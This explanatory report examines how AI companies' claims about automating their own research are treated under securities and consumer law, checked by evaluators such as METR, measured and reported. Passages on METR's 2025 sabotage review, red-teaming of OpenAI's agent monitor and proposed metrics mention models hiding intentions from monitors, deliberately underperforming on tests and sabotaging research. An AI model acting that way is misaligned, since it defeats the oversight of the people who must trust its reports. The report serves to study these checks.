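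Vague praise carries even less legal risk, because courts call it puffery and assume that nobody relies on it. OpenAI's phrases "powerful acceleration" and "early signs of recursive self-improvement" are too vague for a plaintiff to prove false. As a result, Anthropic took more legal risk by publishing "more than 80%" with a footnote than OpenAI did with "early signs", even though the figure is much more useful to readers.

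Securities law and consumer law both treat a literally true statement as misleading when it leaves out something that changes its meaning. Anthropic's 64% figure for research judgment would have been such a half-truth if the company hadn't explained how it picked the test cases. Anthropic did explain this, but The Next Web left the explanation out. These laws cover companies that sell products or securities, not newspapers that report on them. A headline saying that AI "will soon" improve itself doesn't break these laws, and a company isn't normally liable for a headline it didn't write or endorse.

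Amodei's "absolutely true" remark is more open to legal challenge than most such claims because it stated a present fact that Anthropic's records could contradict. But he qualified it within moments, and a plaintiff would have to show that the difference between 70% and 90% mattered to an investor or customer.

### One sentence under three laws

OpenAI's description of GPT-5.3-Codex as "instrumental in creating itself" shows how these rules work in practice.

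Under securities law, the claim would matter to an investor who bought shares in the hope of self-improving AI. But OpenAI was a private company in February 2026, so a plaintiff would first have to connect the claim to a particular purchase of its shares. Proving the claim misleading would then be hard, because OpenAI had also published the model's low rating for self-improvement and details of what staff did. The claim would be easier to challenge in a prospectus that omitted the rating, and buyers would not have to prove that OpenAI intended to mislead them.

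The FTC would ask how a reasonable customer understood OpenAI's sentence. It would probably lose, because even if some customers took the sentence literally, a software company choosing a coding tool cares mostly about how well the tool writes code. The FTC's chances would be much better if OpenAI had written that the model created itself with no action required from engineers, since that claim would be as specific as Tesla's and OpenAI's own post would contradict it.

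California's SB 53 was in force when OpenAI made the announcement, but the sentence isn't about catastrophic risk. The clause fits the system card better, so the card carries more risk under the law than the sentence does. If OpenAI had known that the model was dangerously good at automating research and had still rated it below "High", the state could argue that the company had misled the public about how it was managing the risk. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this.

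Anthropic's statement in August that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace of progress is harder to judge, because a factor of 2 is a threshold in Anthropic's framework. The good-faith exemption would probably protect the statement, since the company's central estimate was just below 2.

### Whether penalties change behaviour

No published study appears to measure whether AI washing cases deter other companies. Velikodny (2026), in *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets*, argues for aggressive enforcement and blames competitive pressure for the false claims. That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that fines of a few hundred thousand dollars outweigh the pressure. The FTC's thirteen cases don't settle the question either, because they could mean that deception is common or that the agency is looking harder.

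Tesla is the best evidence that a penalty can change a large company's wording. It kept the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing for years after the DMV filed its accusations, then dropped it within the 60 days allowed when it faced a month without sales in the state. The threat of losing sales seems to have worked where the accusations alone had only partly worked. But Tesla did not drop the name until February 2026, nearly five years after the advertising at issue began in May 2021. At that speed, an order about an AI model would arrive long after the company had replaced the model.

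The smaller cases are less informative. Air AI's owners are out of the business, so the order against them will stop them from repeating the claim, but it is weak evidence about companies that can afford lawyers. None of the advisers and start-ups in these cases develops leading models.

The share offerings should provide a better test of whether liability makes companies careful. If it does, Anthropic's announcements should claim less, relative to its evidence, once its shares are trading than they did in 2025 and early 2026. Researchers could grade both sets of announcements on the same scale. They would also need to grade interviews and social media posts, in case the boldest claims move there.

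## Outside checks of AI companies' claims

Courts and regulators deal with few false statements, often years after companies made them, so they can't tell the public whether a figure announced this week has good evidence behind it. Outside assessors can come closer because they don't work for the company but get some access to its data to check its claim. In return, the company usually gets some control over what they publish, so readers need to know the terms of the assessment as well as its conclusion.

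### METR at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, reports that it took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

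According to Brinsa, the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR saw scores for unreleased models. It also learned when models became available to most of Anthropic's staff, which let it put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records and what employees said.

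METR alone chose the methods and wrote the conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information before publication. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted information.

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions, including the estimate that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and its report described other important redactions where they occurred. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

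METR also reported that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. So publishing the evidence might not settle how fast Anthropic is progressing, but it would let other experts challenge METR's interpretation.

### What a reader can still verify

Readers can still check METR's comparison period and see how far the benchmark estimate moves under different assumptions. They can also compare Anthropic's released models with scores that other groups publish. They can see which conclusions depend on hidden evidence, but they can't check that evidence or judge whether METR weighed it well. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

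Outsiders' scores of Anthropic's future models will partly test the claim, but they can't show how much of the acceleration came from AI.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the rest of the report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December, refusing to provide the unredacted version or the missing information (White, 2026). White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called the decision a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

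Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that reasons for not publishing material don't justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it private. This is a good argument, since Anthropic says its worry is about rival developers. Anthropic could reply that each additional reader makes a leak more likely. Evaluators have had security problems too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

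Press reports have emphasized different parts of these terms. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. 春夏冬's Japanese story *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* ("Anthropic gives six people at outside evaluator METR employee-level access") (2026) adds in its headline that the company has no veto over publication of the risk analysis. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports in its opening sentence that Anthropic can still require redactions. Both can be true, because a company that cannot block a conclusion can still be able to remove the evidence for it. A reader who saw only one of these stories would probably trust METR's future reports too much or too little.

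Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the things evaluators need. They shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it for money or operations. METR meets the financial test well. It reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, and it worked at Anthropic unpaid. It is less independent operationally, because its six staff there use Anthropic's equipment and offices, and Anthropic controls the access they need. Keeping sensitive data on the company's own machines is sensible, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. METR has published disagreements with Anthropic, which is some evidence that this hasn't stopped it from criticising the company.

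Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation work, but she is right about repeatable tests. In another check, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found new weaknesses. Another team could try the same attacks if OpenAI gave it access, but repeating METR's judgment about Anthropic would require the hidden records.

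### The 2025 sabotage review

A year earlier, METR had reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on "sabotage risk", which argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to take harmful actions on their own that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with this conclusion but objected to some of the reasoning.

The process began on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic shared a draft with its proposed redactions. METR read the unredacted report, an internal critique by another Anthropic team, samples of test data and some internal evidence of Opus 4's abilities. It also gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability or seen it deliberately perform badly on tests.

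The checklist was useful. Anthropic first answered that it had put a negligible amount of training pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning, where monitors look for them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR also reduced its objections from 6 significant and 17 minor in an earlier version of the review to 3 significant and 9 minor.

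METR acknowledged the limits of this method. It couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist. To test them, it asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers, and Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers on Slack. By the time of publication, METR had completed one interview and found no substantial inconsistencies. It couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective compute had gone into each model. METR also recommended that Anthropic put more effort into recording incidents, because a report of no concerning incidents is reassuring only if someone has looked for them.

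Anthropic reviewed the text under a nondisclosure agreement before publication. METR had an informal understanding that the review was to catch leaks rather than to approve conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes.

Redactions were handled better in 2025 than in 2026. In 2025, Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions, and METR judged their scope, the reasons for them, whether they balanced commercial interests against openness, and whether they affected any disagreement. The redactions were fairly small, marked in place, and justified in METR's opinion. In 2026, METR repeated Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it. A public opinion from METR on whether each kind of redaction was necessary would have helped readers without revealing secrets.

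The two remaining checks are lighter. In one, METR (2026) drafted a summary for Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text. The other is the misalignment review by Jurkovic and colleagues.

| Check | What METR had | Anthropic's power over METR's text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, written and spoken answers | Review before publication | No changes |
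| Mythos 5.1 summary, September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, 10 working days with the model | Could review and edit | METR approved the final text |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Internal risk report only | Could redact or veto | No redactions |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence redacted |

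All four are "independent" checks by the same organisation, but they justify very different levels of confidence. The acceleration assessment had some of the best access, but its published version left out the most evidence. The subject probably explains much of this, since a company's rate of progress depends on training data and methods that its rivals would want.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but was writing independently, argues that talk of outside "verification" is premature because companies don't make standard claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Most autonomy claims have the same problem. An auditor of company accounts can rely on agreed definitions of revenue and profit, but there is no agreed definition of "leading" 26% of research.

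### Measures that companies could report

One way to reduce exaggerated claims is to agree on the measures before anyone announces a result. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen. The lead researchers are at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. The researchers want companies to track the measures and governments to support the effort, with the most sensitive figures going only to auditors or officials.

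The second column below summarises their view of how practical each measure is. They warn about some of the distortions in the third column, such as selective reporting and training on the tests. The others are inferences from how each measure works.

| Measure | How practical | How a company could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | High | Publish only good scores, or train on the tests |
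| AI alone against people and mixed teams | Moderate, because trials are expensive | Recruit weaker people, or pick tasks that suit AI |
| Share of planted sabotage that oversight catches | Low to moderate | Plant sabotage that is easy to catch |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Train the model to pass them |
| Fall in compute needed to reach a given score | Moderate to high | Choose the benchmark that improved most |
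| Staff surveys | Fairly easy | Poll the keenest users |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Fairly easy | Define "high-stakes" narrowly |
| How researchers spend their time | Needs tracking software | Log waiting for an agent as "oversight" |
| Defects in AI's work, by level of human checking | Hard | Look less carefully for defects |
| Incidents of AI undermining research | Needs some effort | Monitor less, and so find fewer |
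| Number and performance of researchers | Fairly easy | Move work to contractors |
| Division of compute among activities | Fairly easy | Relabel the activities |
| Compute's share of research spending | Fairly easy | Leave share awards out of staff costs |
| List of actions AI may take without approval | Fairly easy | Require approvals that staff give without looking |

A company could report most of the "fairly easy" measures every quarter. Some would be weak evidence of autonomy even if nobody distorted them. Suppose a company spends $8 billion on compute and $2 billion on research staff, so compute is 80% of the total. If it doubles its compute spending and keeps the same staff, compute rises to $16 billion of $18 billion, or 89%, although AI may be doing no more of the research.

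METR criticised an earlier Anthropic survey partly because its questions weren't detailed enough. METR's own survey asked separately about speed and value. A company that asks only about speed will get a more impressive number, which helps it sell a coding tool but is unwelcome when it is trying to stay below a safety threshold.

The measures of AI's role in high-stakes decisions and of what it may do without approval are the most useful for checking autonomy claims, because they show who makes decisions. If a company announces that its agents run experiments autonomously, its permission list should show that the agents may start expensive training runs without asking anyone. The list can't show whether people read what they approve, so a second measure is needed. If researchers spend less time checking while AI's output and its defects rise, the approvals are probably becoming a formality.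 Chan and colleagues also recommend combining the measures, since each has different weaknesses. This makes cheating harder too, because a company would have to distort several figures consistently.

One suggestion is that governments could collect sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would help officials see how fast automation is spreading, but wouldn't let them check one company's announcement.

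### Advice for reporters

The best-known guide to reporting on AI came out in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, both then at Princeton, reviewed more than 50 news articles and listed 18 common pitfalls, including treating company spokespeople as neutral, repeating publicity phrases, playing down human labour and printing performance numbers without caveats.

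Most of the list is still useful. It warns, for example, about articles that present a system's limitations only as the opinion of sceptics. Scientific American's June story on Anthropic's essay came close to this. It quoted a critic but left out the company's own warning about lines of code, so readers could mistake a problem Anthropic had conceded for a difference of opinion.

The warning about unjustified claims of future progress now needs to be applied more carefully. In March 2025, Amodei forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code. Reporters would have been right to press him for evidence, but dismissing the forecast as nonsense would have been further from the truth than the forecast itself.

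The Associated Press added a chapter on AI to its stylebook in 2023, which advises against language that gives AI systems human characteristics. This is good advice, but humanlike wording is probably not the most urgent problem, since Hou and colleagues found that it hardly changed readers' opinions. Many newsrooms have since written rules on AI, but these mostly cover journalists' own use of chatbots and don't help a reporter decide what to do with a company's claim that AI did 80% of something.

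Reporters can put a company's claims in context in one sentence. In June, Tom's Hardware reported that all of Anthropic's figures were "self-reported and unaudited" and had appeared days after the company filed to go public. This was accurate, and readers were still free to believe the figures.

When an outside group has checked a company's claim, news reports should say so. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) carried the Associated Press story on METR's assessment, with a summary that leaves out the real comparison period and the limit to well-specified tasks. White's letter to Parliament, written for the company under scrutiny, included both. The "reportedly" in the headline adds some doubt but no information, and "METR checked this, but Anthropic let it publish little of the evidence" would have told readers much more.

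### How to read an autonomy claim

The errors described in earlier sections suggest six things to check in an autonomy claim from a company or newspaper.

1. **The task.** Find out what people asked the AI to do and whether somebody had fixed the test of success in advance.
2. **The baseline.** A multiple needs a starting point. "Eight times as much" depends on the year, the people and the tools in the comparison.
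3. **What is counted.** A percentage may refer to lines of code, actions, hours or decisions.
4. **Human decisions.** List what people chose, approved and corrected. If the announcement mentions nobody, look in the technical document.
5. **Attempts discarded.** An agent that succeeds 20% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 independent attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁶). Both "it solved the problem" and "it usually fails" would be true.
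6. **Who checked.** Find out whether anybody outside the company saw the evidence, how much they saw and whether they could publish it.

A missing answer doesn't make a claim false. It limits how much a reader can conclude from it.

Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 statement by Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. They reasonably use the figure as evidence that developers have widely adopted AI tools. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both companies, had told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code and that engineers then reviewed and accepted it.

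| Line | The 50% figure |
|---|---|
| Task | Producing code. Deciding what to build and whether to release it are separate jobs. |
| Baseline | More than a quarter in October 2024. Neither figure compares engineers' output with and without AI. |
| What is counted | A share of new code. Accepting a suggested line and delegating a whole feature could both count as "AI-generated". |
| Human decisions | Not part of the percentage. In 2024, engineers reviewed and accepted the code. |
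| Attempts discarded | Unknown. If only accepted code counts, suggestions that engineers rejected have disappeared from the total. |
| Who checked | Alphabet supplied the number. Chan and colleagues cite it but didn't test it. |

The figure doesn't show how much more Google's engineers produce. Their total code output has doubled if they write as much by hand as they did before AI, because 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, but it hasn't changed if they write half as much by hand. Under Kwa's formula, even a doubling would make them only about 1.4 times as productive, assuming that half their work used to be coding and that the extra code is as useful as the old.

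The claim isn't exaggerated as far as anyone outside can tell. It is quite believable beside Anthropic's measured share of more than 80% in May. The exaggeration would come from a headline saying that AI now does half of Google's engineering, which is easy to imagine and has no support in the figure. A company that wanted to prevent that headline could replace "50% of new code at Google is AI-generated" with this:

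"By our own count, AI tools produced about half of Google's new code; this doesn't measure how much of the engineering they did."
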